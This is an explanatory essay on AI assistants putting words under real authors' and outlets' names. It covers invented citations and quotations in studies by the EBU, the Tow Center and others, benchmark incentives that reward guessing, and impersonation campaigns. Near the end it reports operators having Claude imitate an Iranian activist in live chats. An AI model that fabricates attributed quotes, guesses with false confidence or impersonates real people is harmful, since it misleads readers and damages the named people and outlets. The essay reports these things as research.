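# Should AI assistants write text under the names of real authors and news outlets?

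## What a byline claims, and how an assistant can put words under one

An attribution is any sign that shows readers whose words a text contains, such as a byline (the line naming an article's author), a newspaper's masthead, a signature, quotation marks or a citation. AI assistants, which are systems built on language models that write text or take actions at a person's request, can produce attributions as easily as any other text. Some of what they produce carries the name of a real journalist, expert or news outlet who had nothing to do with it. This is false attribution, which means presenting words as those of a real person or outlet (the named party) who did not write, say or approve them. Sometimes a user asks for it, as a joke or as a forgery, and sometimes the assistant makes up an article or a quotation that nobody requested. Whether an assistant should ever write such text, and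 on what conditions, depends first on how readers use the name.

### What a reader learns from a name

In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) split the everyday idea of a speaker into three roles. The animator produces the sounds, the author selects the sentiments and the wording, and the principal is the person "who is committed to what the words say". In casual conversation one person fills all three roles, but a politician who delivers a speechwriter's text is its animator and principal without being its author. A byline names a principal. Most readers will assume that it also names the author, but a columnist whose editor has rewritten half her sentences is still committed to what they say.

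Marsili (2024), in *The definition of assertion*, argues that this commitment has two parts. The first is accountability, meaning that if the claim is false, other people may criticise the speaker and her reputation suffers. The second is discursive responsibility, meaning that if someone asks "Is that true?", she must either support the claim or take it back. A speaker can have the second responsibility without the first. For example, a debater who openly argues for a thesis she rejects must give her opponents arguments for it, but nobody may blame her if it is false. Marsili defines asserting something as saying it explicitly, presenting it as true and taking on both responsibilities.

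The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likens this to signing a contract. It also reports the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's idea that a speaker who asserts something authorises her hearers to pass challenges back to her. If a resident repeats a columnist's figures at a council meeting and a councillor objects, the resident can tell the councillor to ask the columnist. But if the column is fake, the columnist has no grounds to offer, because she never made the claim.

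Marsili's account also explains why it helps to know a speaker's name. Anonymous speakers are still answerable in principle, but they know that nobody can find them, and their audience knows that they know. The audience therefore loses one ordinary reason to trust them, that they have something to lose. A forged byline is worse for the reader than no byline, because a reputation appears to be at risk while the person who produced the text risks nothing.

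Working journalists describe bylines in much the same terms. The media-criticism site Press Watch holds reporters personally responsible for whatever appears under their names, though it mostly blames badly conceived political stories on the editors who assigned and approved them. By putting its name on a story, an outlet claims that it chose to publish it. When the New York Times expanded its reporters' biography pages, as Nieman Lab (2024) reported, the columnist Charles M. Blow used his to tell readers that everything he publishes is fact-checked and edited. The paper also found that readers liked to see contact details, though most had no wish to use them and were satisfied just knowing they could reach someone.

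A byline shows readers whom to ask about a report and whom to blame for it, but it doesn't guarantee that the report is true. According to Reich's *Constrained authors* (2010), newspapers at first avoided bylines to keep an anonymous, authoritative voice, but eventually gave in to journalists who wanted public credit. Reich concludes that bylines are "an indirect admission" that news is a fallible human account, as quoted in *Bylines Paved the Way for Celebrity Journalists* (Americans for Ben-Gurion University).

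### Why readers lean on it

Readers have neither the time nor the means to check most of what they read, so they judge the text by the name on it. In *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword*, Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues (2025) measured this effect by showing each of 2,580 British WhatsApp users one mocked-up message about climate change or voter identification laws. The message was either true or false, and appeared with or without the BBC News logo and a link. Participants rated its accuracy from 0 (definitely false) to 4 (definitely true).

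| | With BBC News as source | With no source |
|---|---|---|
| True message | 2.01 | 1.84 |
| False message | 1.89 | 1.65 |

The BBC's name raised belief in a message by about 0.2 points overall, slightly more than the message being true did. A false message with the logo was believed about as much as a true message without it. The name raised belief in both true and false messages, and Vaccari and colleagues found no evidence for their expectation that it would help false ones more. Participants who saw the logo were also less inclined to ask the sender for more information, a check that might have exposed a fake. These effects are small. The presence of the source explained one percent or less of the variation in any answer, and the BBC is unusually trusted, so a local paper's name may well have less effect. Still, the direction agrees with decades of research on source credibility, and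 *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports a similar effect in an AI model that reads images.

A borrowed name adds the most credibility to a text that few people would trust without it. In Britain, only 6% of people say they trust answers from AI chatbots, according to Press Gazette's coverage of the 2026 Digital News Report, an international survey of news audiences. Vaccari and colleagues report that 61% of the British public trusted the BBC in 2023. The figures come from different years, but the gap is large.

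Citations affect readers in a similar way. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, gave people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Participants trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, though people who already doubt an answer may be the most likely to check. Press Gazette reports that 42% of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original sources, so even by their own account, most don't do so regularly.

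### How the words come to carry the name

Four parties are involved. The user types a request. The product's maker is the company that offers the assistant, and it may have trained the model itself or rented it from another firm. It can also write standing instructions that the model receives before anything the user types. The named party, the author or outlet in the byline, often knows nothing about the exchange. The reader is whoever ends up with the text, which may be the user or someone who gets it third-hand in a group chat and doesn't know an assistant was involved.

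A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It generates a byline in the same way as the sentences beneath it. Without web search, the model has no archive to look things up in, only the numerical weights set during training. *FAccT-Checked* (2026) points out that these are enough to reproduce a particular news organisation's writing conventions. They are also enough to produce a plausible headline that the organisation never ran, since a plausible continuation need not match any real article. With web search, software sends a query to a search engine and adds text from the results to the model's input. The model can then use a real article and link to it, but it still generates the answer token by token,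 so a genuine link can appear beside a sentence that the linked article does not contain.

The ways a real name gets onto such a text differ in who chose the name (the model, the user or the product's maker) and in whether the eventual reader is told that the words are not the named party's. A model "chooses" a name only in the sense that the name appears in the output although nobody asked for it.

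The word "eventual" matters because labels can be lost when content is copied. In 2018, a video in the style of a BBC bulletin, reporting the outbreak of nuclear war between Russia and NATO, went viral on WhatsApp. A company had made it to see how its clients would react to a disaster. The original carried a notice that it was fiction, but Vaccari and colleagues recount that the viral copies lacked the notice and that the BBC had to issue a clarification. The clip circulated again four years later.

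### One column, five versions

This example uses an invented columnist, Mara Ellwood, of an invented newspaper, the Northport Courier, and a short column against the town's new water charges. The column complains that under a flat charge a pensioner who fills one kettle a day pays as much as a household with a swimming pool, and it calls on the council to think again. An assistant produces this column, word for word, on five occasions.

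- **The labelled spoof.** A user who runs a humorous newsletter asks for a send-up of Ellwood and prints the result under the heading "Parody: Mara Ellwood did not write this".
- **The fake clipping.** Another user asks for the column laid out as a cutting, with the Courier's masthead, Ellwood's byline and last Tuesday's date, and posts it in a residents' group without comment.
- **The requested draft.** Ellwood, short of time, gives the assistant her notes and asks for a draft. She reads it, agrees with it and files it under her own name.
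- **The invented citation.** A student asks what local critics think of the charges. The answer presents the column as a quotation from "Mara Ellwood, Northport Courier, 14 March". The Courier never printed it.
- **The product advice.** A household-budgeting app offers "advice from Mara Ellwood". A customer asks about his water bill, and the column appears beside her photograph. Ellwood has never heard of the app.

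| Version | Who chose the name | What the reader is told |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled spoof | A user | That Ellwood did not write it |
| Fake clipping | A user | Nothing |
| Requested draft | Ellwood, as the user | Nothing, but she has made the words her own |
| Invented citation | The model | Nothing |
| Product advice | The product's maker | Nothing |

The spoof and the clipping differ only in what the reader is told. In Marsili's terms, the spoof presents nothing as Ellwood's assertion, so nobody can fairly hold her to it. If someone crops off the heading, the spoof becomes the clipping. (Pastiche and parody raise the questions of how plain the signal has to be and whether an obvious joke needs a label at all.) Clippings of this kind already circulate, and a forger does not need AI to make one. Vaccari and colleagues note that in August 2024 Elon Musk amplified a post on X containing a fabricated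 screenshot of a Daily Telegraph headline, credited to one of the paper's own reporters.

The clipping, the citation and the app's advice all leave the reader uninformed, but they differ in who chose the name. That affects who knows that something is wrong and where someone could stop it. The person who ordered the clipping knows it is false, and the assistant could decline the request. The student doesn't know anything is wrong and may put the quotation into an essay in good faith, and he made no improper request for the assistant to refuse. In the app, the decision to use Ellwood's name came before the customer typed anything, and it applies to every later customer too.

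The clipping and the draft are harder to tell apart, because a user chose the name in both and neither carries a notice. They differ in who the user is. Ellwood can commit herself to sentences she did not write, as the politician does with the speechwriter's, which makes the attribution true, but a stranger cannot do this for her. An assistant usually cannot tell who is typing, and "write my Courier column on the water charges" reads the same whether it comes from Ellwood or from someone trying to impersonate her.

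Ellwood's readers might still want to know that software wrote the draft, and they probably wouldn't notice on their own. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) cites several studies in which people seldom recognised AI text without cues or experience. But that complaint is about how Ellwood works, and she can answer it herself.

The spoof differs from the citation and from the app's advice on both questions. The draft differs from all the other versions because Ellwood put her own name on it.

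### Names with nobody behind them

Invented experts and reporters are a separate problem, because they deceive readers without attributing words to a real person. Tangermann (2026), in *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer*, reported that the website Space Daily ran articles under the name of a NASA engineer whom its new owner had made up. Waugh (2026), in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*, could find no proof that a "Dr Eleni Nicolaou" exists, although she had appeared in the media more than 30 times.

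An invented person can, however, be presented as working for a real organisation. Over two months, a site called News-USA Today quoted five invented experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, according to *‘News’ Site Keeps Hallucinating EFF Staffers* (Richman, 2026) on the group's own blog. After the EFF tried to contact it, the site published another story quoting an invented executive director. The EFF is the named party here, because readers would take the quotations for its position, so this is false attribution in the full sense, whether or not the site used AI to write them.

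## Sources the assistant invents: articles, quotations and citations

An invented source is an article, quotation or citation that an assistant makes up without being asked to and credits to a real person or outlet, like the column the student received under Mara Ellwood's name.

In 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, the Guardian discovered that the chatbot had cited an article the paper never published. According to MediaPost's *Fake 'Guardian' Article Attributed To ChatGPT, Publication Forms AI Working Group*, a researcher had come across a reference to the article, which the paper had apparently run a few years before. Staff searched at length and asked the reporter named in the byline before concluding that it had never existed. InsideHook's *ChatGPT Has Been Making Up Fake Articles by “The Guardian”* explains that ChatGPT made up the reference when asked about articles on the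 subject. Chris Moran, the paper's head of editorial innovation, wrote that the piece seemed "believable to the person who absolutely hadn't written it".

Futurism reported a similar case from the same period. A journalist contacted the AI researcher Kate Crawford because ChatGPT had named her as a leading critic of the podcaster Lex Fridman and had given links and citations as support. Crawford said they were all fabricated.

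### How a model arrives at an article that doesn't exist

The Guardian reporter's reaction is understandable. In the training text, a reporter's name often appears near the subjects she covers, and citations follow a regular pattern of name, headline, outlet and date. When a user asks for articles on one of those subjects, the most likely output is a citation in that pattern, with her name and a headline like those her paper runs.

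*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking three assistants for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Without searching the web, each gave a different title that was plausible for a computer scientist but wrong.

Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to both stages of training. In the first stage, the model learns to imitate a large body of text, and they prove that this leads to errors even if every statement in the text is true. The proof compares generating statements with the easier task of judging them. Take a test in which half the statements are valid and half are plausible but false. Count the model as accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible false statements. Then:

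error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − V/E − δ

The error rate is the share of what the model generates that is false, and the misjudgement rate is the share of test items it gets wrong. V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the probability that the model accepts a statement it generated and the probability that it accepts a statement from the training text. Ordinary training keeps this difference small. For birthdays, V/E is also small, because each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones. A model that can't distinguish someone's true birthday from the false ones will therefore generate false ones.

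A model is more likely to get a fact wrong if the fact rarely appears in the training text. Einstein's birthday appears many times, and large models seldom get it wrong. Other birthdays may appear only once, perhaps in an obituary. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training.

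An assistant can partly predict a headline from the story, but not its date or the number in its web address. Many writers mention a famous investigation, while a local reporter's story on water charges may appear in the assistant's training data once or not at all. By this reasoning, invented citations should be more common for lesser-known journalists and smaller papers.

Invented sources are not inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, output "I don't know" to everything else and never invent an answer. The second stage of training, which turns the raw model into an assistant, could teach it to say "I don't know" more often. But developers judge their models by benchmarks, and most benchmarks reward guessing. Of the ten popular ones that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine mark each answer simply as right or wrong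 and give no points for "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of naming the right article, a guess earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero.

The proposed remedy is to change how tests are marked and state the new rule in each question. The model should answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake loses nine points. A guess with a 30% chance of being right then scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6 on average, so the model does better by saying "I don't know". The argument for changing the incentives this way is theoretical and doesn't show how much it would reduce invented citations in practice.

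### What web search changes

Even when web search gives a model real articles to work from, the model can still guess their addresses. In June 2024, Nieman Lab asked ChatGPT for links to the best-known investigations of publishers that had licensed their work to OpenAI. It got false links for at least ten of them, including the Associated Press, the Financial Times and Le Monde, in addition to an earlier case at Business Insider. ChatGPT's address for a story in The Atlantic had the right section, year and month, but it had "dataset" instead of "database" and a slightly different number at the end. One would expect this error from a model that has learned the format of the magazine's addresses but not this particular address.

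ChatGPT nearly always named the right outlet in these tests. OpenAI had just introduced links in parentheses after a claim, and these were far more reliable than links elsewhere in the answer. OpenAI declined to say how it produced either type, but software may have copied the links in parentheses from the search results. The company said the citation features it had promised publishers were still in development.

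The search can also return the wrong page. In February 2026, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about the same day's BBC News reports. The best systems answered more than 90% correctly. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) breaks down the 1,497 wrong answers. In 38.8%, the chatbot had found no sufficiently relevant page, and in another 32.7%, it had answered from a page on the same subject with different facts. When a chatbot found the right page, it almost always answered correctly.

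A BBC Hindi article put the Indian share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%. One chatbot found an English-language industry site that listed 10–12%, and answered 10%. A user who had asked what the BBC reported would wrongly attribute the 10% figure to the BBC.

Users can also introduce the error themselves. Suzgun and colleagues altered one detail in some of the questions, such as who had said something. The four leading models they tested this way scored between 88% and 96% on the ordinary questions, but on the altered ones accuracy fell to 70% for Grok 4 and 19% for GPT-5. Someone who half-remembers a column and asks why Ellwood wrote it may well get an explanation, even if someone else wrote it.

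Finally, an assistant may cite the right page but quote words that are not on it. The BBC asked Perplexity, an AI search service, why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike. Sharon Graham, their union's leader, had said that her members "can't afford to have savage pay cuts of up to £8,000". Perplexity's answer quoted her as saying that they "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000". This would have been acceptable as a paraphrase, but the quotation marks make it a false statement about what she said. The answer also contained two quotations, credited to the union and to the city council, that the BBC could not find anywhere.

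### The broadcasters' study

The Birmingham answer comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the largest test so far in which journalists judged assistants' answers about news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Some broadcasters added questions of local interest. The questions were based on what audiences search for, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "Is Trump starting a trade war?". Each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible.

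Journalists rated about 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising. The main results cover the 2,709 answers to the common questions, of which 45% had at least one significant issue and 81% had some issue. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%.

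| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The 31% figure covers other sourcing errors besides invented sources. The journalists counted a sourcing error if the cited page didn't support the claim, if the answer cited no sources, or if it made a claim about its sources that was wrong or impossible to verify. An answer without links is hard to check, but it doesn't attribute to anyone something they didn't say. Missing links account for much of Gemini's poor result, as 42% of its answers linked to no specific page.

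Gemini's other problem, which was more serious for the broadcasters, was using phrases such as "according to CBC News" with a link to another outlet or no link. The journalists found this in 54% of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. The EBU suspects that the wording of the questions contributed, because they asked for a particular broadcaster's reporting and Gemini may have responded by naming it. If so, users who don't ask for a particular outlet would see this less often.

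Direct quotations appeared in 1,053 answers, and 12% of those answers had significant errors in the quotations. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which leaves about 10% for ChatGPT and Perplexity together. Some quotations could not be traced to any source. For example, Gemini quoted a description of the Hungarian leader Viktor Orbán as "Putin's bridgehead in the EU", which was not on the page it cited. Other quotations were genuine but attributed to the wrong person. ChatGPT credited Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, with a remark by his economy minister, although the article it cited named her correctly.

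Gemini also listed Sweden's SVT among Orbán's critics. SVT called this "deeply troubling" because it had only reported on such criticism. In another answer, Gemini presented a joke from a satirical Radio France programme as the station's factual reporting and added words to the quotation. Such errors can damage a broadcaster that did nothing wrong, because audiences hold the named outlet partly responsible.

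Some answers included plausible links to pages that had never existed, a few of them on the broadcasters' own sites. Norway's NRK feared that readers would think it had quietly removed stories on divisive subjects. Two years earlier, Moran had written at the Guardian that invented articles could feed conspiracy theories about deleted coverage.

The journalists may have been strict, since they were rating how assistants treated their own employers' work. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters, which could reflect differences between judges as well as between languages. On the other hand, the questions were not designed to trip the assistants up, and the assistants had better access than usual because the broadcasters had lifted the technical blocks on their sites.

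The assistants were also improving. When the BBC ran a similar test on its own in December 2024, 51% of the answers had a significant issue. In the later round, 37% of the answers to the BBC's questions did. But the assistants had also become less likely to decline. They refused only 17 of all 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's first round. Kalai and colleagues' argument would lead us to expect this from systems that developers tune to give an answer.

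### Citation tests in 2025 and 2026

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review, describes a more direct test of citation by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. In February 2025, the center's researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave eight AI search tools an excerpt from each article, and asked for its headline, publisher, date and web address. The task was easy by ordinary standards, because the researchers had picked excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

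The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the 1,600 queries, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. DeepSeek credited the excerpt to the wrong source 115 times out of 200. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers and never declined to answer. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok found more of the articles than the free ones but also gave more wrong answers, because they declined fewer queries.

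Licensing deals didn't guarantee better results. OpenAI had an agreement covering the San Francisco Chronicle, yet ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from that paper. The tools in the test often named a source they had not found. But few people use an assistant this way, and the researchers ran each query only once, so the test doesn't measure how often this happens in normal use.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the links in answers from ten systems by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had never stored a copy of the page. The archive has gaps, so a few of these pages may once have existed. By this measure, between 3% and 13% of links were invented. The rate was 10.7% for "deep research"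 agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, and 4.8% for models with ordinary search. For four of the OpenAI models, every dead link was invented.

In a larger test of newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), Rao and colleagues found that 8.2% of about 168,000 links were dead. For these models, they did not separate invented links from links to pages that had gone offline. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the fewest pages per question and had the lowest share of dead links, so a long list of references is not evidence that an answer is reliable.

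The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has begun to question leading chatbots every day. Its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, found that many answers were accurate but that the chatbots were inconsistent about crediting claims to sources. In March 2026, Columbia Journalism Review's *Did I Really Say That?* stated that the citation problem found by the Tow Center was not improving, but gave no new figures.

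These results suggest that answers have become more accurate faster than citations have. An assistant that answers more than nine in ten questions correctly may still attach dead links to its answers. None of these tests covers the models that companies released in the second half of 2026, which may well do better. The 2026 tests also provide little evidence about quotations, because Suzgun and colleagues scored answers and Rao and colleagues scored links. The best figure for misquotation is still the EBU's 12%, from models that are now a year and a half old.

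### From the chat window into print

An invented quotation does more damage once a user repeats it as fact, and even experienced journalists can make this mistake. Peter Vandermeersch had edited the Dutch newspaper NRC and run the Irish division of the publisher Mediahuis, where he was a fellow for "Journalism and Society". In early 2026 the freelance journalist Menno van den Bos looked into Vandermeersch's newsletter. According to Columbia Journalism Review, 15 of its 53 posts contained quotations that were AI-generated or otherwise fabricated. One post quoted eight commentators, academics and journalists from a Tow Center project on the future of journalism, but van den Bos couldn't find any of the quotations there or anywhere else. Mediahuis suspended Vandermeersch.

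Vandermeersch explained that he had summarised reports with AI tools, trusted the summaries and then presented as quotations what should have been paraphrases. One of the people he misquoted replied in Columbia Journalism Review that there had been nothing to paraphrase. She had looked for a statement about "immersive knowledge" that she might have made, and found none. If his account is right, the tool first produced sentences that the reports did not contain, and he then put them in quotation marks and attributed them to a speaker. A check limited to quotations would have missed the first step, because a summary has no quotation marks to show a user that the exact words matter.

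Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*, about how AI affects what people believe, came out in May 2026. Five days later a New York Times reporter, Ben Mullin, phoned him about a quotation credited to an anonymous researcher. The Times soon reported on its front page that the book contained quotations made up by AI. In an essay published that October, *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (Rosenbaum, 2026), he accepts responsibility and says 26 quotations failed scrutiny. One of them was attributed to the technology journalist Kara Swisher, who had never said it.

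Rosenbaum had disclosed that he used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine his language. The book had more than 400 citations and went through five rounds of editing with over 4,000 tracked changes. He says this process caught obvious errors, such as dead links, false document numbers and quotations with no source. Some errors that read smoothly survived. He also says the AI tools "fixed" quotations while he was editing, so a quotation can be genuine when a writer enters it and false by the time the book is printed.

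Most users have no editors and check less than Rosenbaum did. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Checking is also slow. Some journalists in the EBU study needed several hours to check a single answer.

### What reduces the problem

Few readers check sources, so the most useful remedies work before the answer reaches them. Rao and colleagues tested one such remedy by giving three models a program for checking links. It tries each web address, looks up dead ones in the Wayback Machine and reports the results, so the model can replace bad links before it finishes. On 435 questions, the share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

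The program still classed 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links as probably invented. It could not classify between 10% and 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and blocks on automated visitors, although a closer check of a sample of these found that 89% were live. The method worked less well with a smaller model, GPT-5 nano, which kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were still broken.

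A working link is only a small improvement, because the page may not support the claim. A model could even pass a test for working links by replacing an invented address with any live page on the subject. Dead links are also the errors that Rosenbaum's editors already caught.

The equivalent remedy for quotations is to compare the words between the quotation marks with the text of the page that the assistant retrieved. If they don't match, the software can delete the quotation marks, fetch the correct wording or drop the sentence. This check needs no judgement about meaning, and it would have flagged Graham's altered sentence and the line about Putin's bridgehead. To catch the remark credited to Zelensky, the software would also have to check the speaker, because those words were on the page.

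Quotation matching also fails once a false quotation has been published. After Vandermeersch published his posts, an assistant could have retrieved one, copied a fabricated sentence exactly and passed the test. An interview or a transcript is therefore better to compare against than someone else's article. Rao and colleagues left invented quotations to future research, so the argument for matching is based on how it works, and not yet on a measured effect.

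Linking to the exact passage instead of the top of a page can't stop an assistant from producing a false quotation, but it would let readers check the quotation at a glance instead of searching through a long article. Rao and colleagues also suggest letting an assistant link only to pages it has visited, which would prevent guessed addresses. Nieman Lab's finding about the links in parentheses gives some support to this suggestion, though it comes from informal tests.

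The evidence for abstaining is clearer, but abstaining has a clear drawback. For *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) asked models from four companies about 2,267 Canadian news stories with web search off. Some of the events happened after the models' training ended, so they could not have been in the training data. ChatGPT and Grok often gave confident accounts of them anyway, for instance stating that the Bank of Canada had held interest rates when it had cut them. Claude usually answered that it did not know. But among the cheaper models, Claude also showed knowledge of only 32% of the earlier stories, compared with about 90% for the other three, which Bridgman and Owen attribute to its tendency to decline when uncertain. (Claude was also the main AI tool they used to carry out the study.) An assistant that abstains this readily will invent fewer sources but also withhold many correct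 answers.

The trade-off is easier for quotations, because an assistant that isn't sure of the exact words can paraphrase without quotation marks and still answer the question. A paraphrase can still misrepresent someone, but it doesn't attribute exact words to them. In the EBU study, Copilot used the fewest direct quotations and had the lowest error rate in them, though its answers were the shortest and the most likely to lack context.

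### Small error rates and large numbers

The Digital News Report 2026, quoted in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), found that 10% of respondents use AI chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier. With that many users, even a low error rate produces a large number of false attributions.

Suppose that assistants worldwide give ten million answers a day that each contain one quotation attributed to a named person or outlet. Suppose also that one user in four checks the quotation and always notices if it is false.

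| Share of quotations that are false | False quotations a day | Unnoticed a day |
|---|---|---|
| 12% (the EBU's rate for answers with quotations) | 1,200,000 | 900,000 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 75,000 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 7,500 |

The bottom row describes an assistant 120 times as reliable as those in the EBU study. If one in a thousand of the quotations that users don't catch in that row ends up in an article, a book or a student's thesis, that is more than 2,700 a year. Assuming that a quarter of users check is also generous for such a reliable assistant. The EBU expects people to trust assistants more as error rates fall, and people who trust an answer have less reason to look up its source.

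## Requested text meant to pass as a real outlet or expert

The person who ordered the fake clipping of Mara Ellwood's column wants readers to believe she wrote it. That intention makes it impersonation, which is false attribution meant to make readers believe the text is genuine. A clumsy copy of a newspaper's website is still impersonation, and so is a convincing copy that contains only true statements, because it deceives readers about who vouches for them. Mina notes in *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (2026) that a planted article can make a legitimate criticism while concealing who commissioned it.

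A successful impersonation needs words that sound like the named party, a convincing visual identity (such as the masthead or the author's photograph), a place of publication that readers won't question, and a way to reach more readers. With the fake clipping, the assistant supplied the words and the layout, while the user chose the residents' group and relied on its members to pass the clipping on.

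Assistants mainly write the text. Those that write code can also build a website, and other AI tools generate faces and voices. Distributing the material is harder to automate. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, said in an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2024) that people running these operations will struggle if they can't get their content in front of people in a way that seems credible.

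### Copies of real news outlets

Forgers were copying news sites before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. That September, the research group EU DisinfoLab exposed a pro-Russian campaign, which it named Doppelganger, that had cloned the websites of at least 17 outlets, including the Guardian and Germany's Bild. In *Cheap Tricks*, a review for the research company Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) report that Meta and the US Treasury have linked Doppelganger to the Russian government and to Russian companies. In 2024 the US Justice Department published examples of the campaign's imitations of the Washington Post and Fox News. The campaign has since adopted AI-generated content, but its sites often fail to attract readers who don't already support the Kremlin.

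Another pro-Russian campaign, Operation Overload, puts the logos of real media outlets on fake videos and images. It then emails newsrooms and fact-checkers to ask whether the material is genuine, hoping they will publish it, even if only to debunk it. Recorded Future (2024), a security company, credits the first findings to the news agency AFP and the research collective antibot4navalny, who called the campaign Matryoshka in January 2024. The Finnish company CheckFirst named it Operation Overload that June.

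In *Operation Overload*, the third CheckFirst report on the campaign, CheckFirst and the non-profit Reset Tech recorded nearly 600 fakes since September 2024. These used the identities of more than 180 people, news outlets and other organisations. Cybersecurity Help's *Russia-aligned operation manipulates audio and images to impersonate experts* cites an analysis of early 2025 in which media outlets, universities and law enforcement together made up over three-quarters of the entities impersonated.

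AI seems to have greatly increased the campaign's output. In *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, Gilbert reports the researchers' figures of 230 pieces of content between July 2023 and June 2024 and 587 in the eight months to May 2025, a rise from about 19 a month to about 73. The researchers attribute the rise to free AI tools, although more staff or money could have had the same effect.

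But these were mostly image and voice generators. In one video, a cloned voice made Isabelle Bourdon, a researcher at the University of Montpellier, appear to urge Germans to riot and vote for the far-right AfD. The original footage showed her discussing a prize she had won. The campaign also sent up to 170,000 emails to newsrooms and fact-checkers, and the researchers found that AI had not written them. A text assistant that refused every request from this campaign would have had little effect on it.

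According to Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, most of the fakes didn't get far beyond the campaign's own network, but some did. Gilbert reports that videos from just 13 TikTok accounts got three million views before the platform demoted them. In February 2025, Elon Musk shared a fake E! News video on X claiming that the American aid agency USAID had paid celebrities to visit Ukraine. The Washington Post's *A Russian fake news ring was struggling. Then it targeted USAID* (2025) treats this as the campaign's breakthrough. As with the fabricated Telegraph headline of 2024, Musk's large following gave the forgery an audience its makers didn't have.

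Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that impersonates individual journalists, relies more on written text. Maldita.es' *‘I found out I’d been impersonated months later’* (2026) describes a fake story that circulated under the names of Euronews and its reporter Jorge Liboreiro shortly before Hungary's election in April 2026. The story claimed that the opposition leader Péter Magyar had attacked Donald Trump and promised to undo agreements with the United States. Liboreiro said the style was very similar to his own and the subject was one he covers. A skilled human could also have imitated his style, so the resemblance doesn't prove that AI wrote the story.

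Other Storm-1516 fakes were much cruder. A site called the London Telegraph used the real Telegraph's typeface and a photograph of its arts writer Helen Brown, but called her "Charlotte Davies" and had her accuse Ukraine's president of corruption.

The related CopyCop network uses language models to plagiarise, translate and rewrite articles from real media. According to Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, it set up more than 200 websites in 2025, some imitating real outlets and others posing as local papers that never existed. Its operators have sometimes left their instructions to the AI in the published text. The posts get little engagement, yet VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, judged the operation's visibility to be very high. Both may be true, since a story can spread through accounts that don't link to the original post.

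### Borrowed experts and invented journalists

Companies that run assistants can sometimes see users preparing an impersonation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several cases in which operators used its model Claude to speak for real people or institutions. During Iran's 2026 war with the United States and Israel, one Iranian operation attributed false claims to the American research institutes CSIS, Brookings and RAND. Another, which Anthropic links to United Arab Emirates officials, set up a front group that copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation and published human-rights reports written for the state.

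In the most elaborate case, operators linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, cloned an Iranian activist's Telegram account. They had Claude read about 8,400 of his posts to copy his style, told it that it was now him, and used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account.

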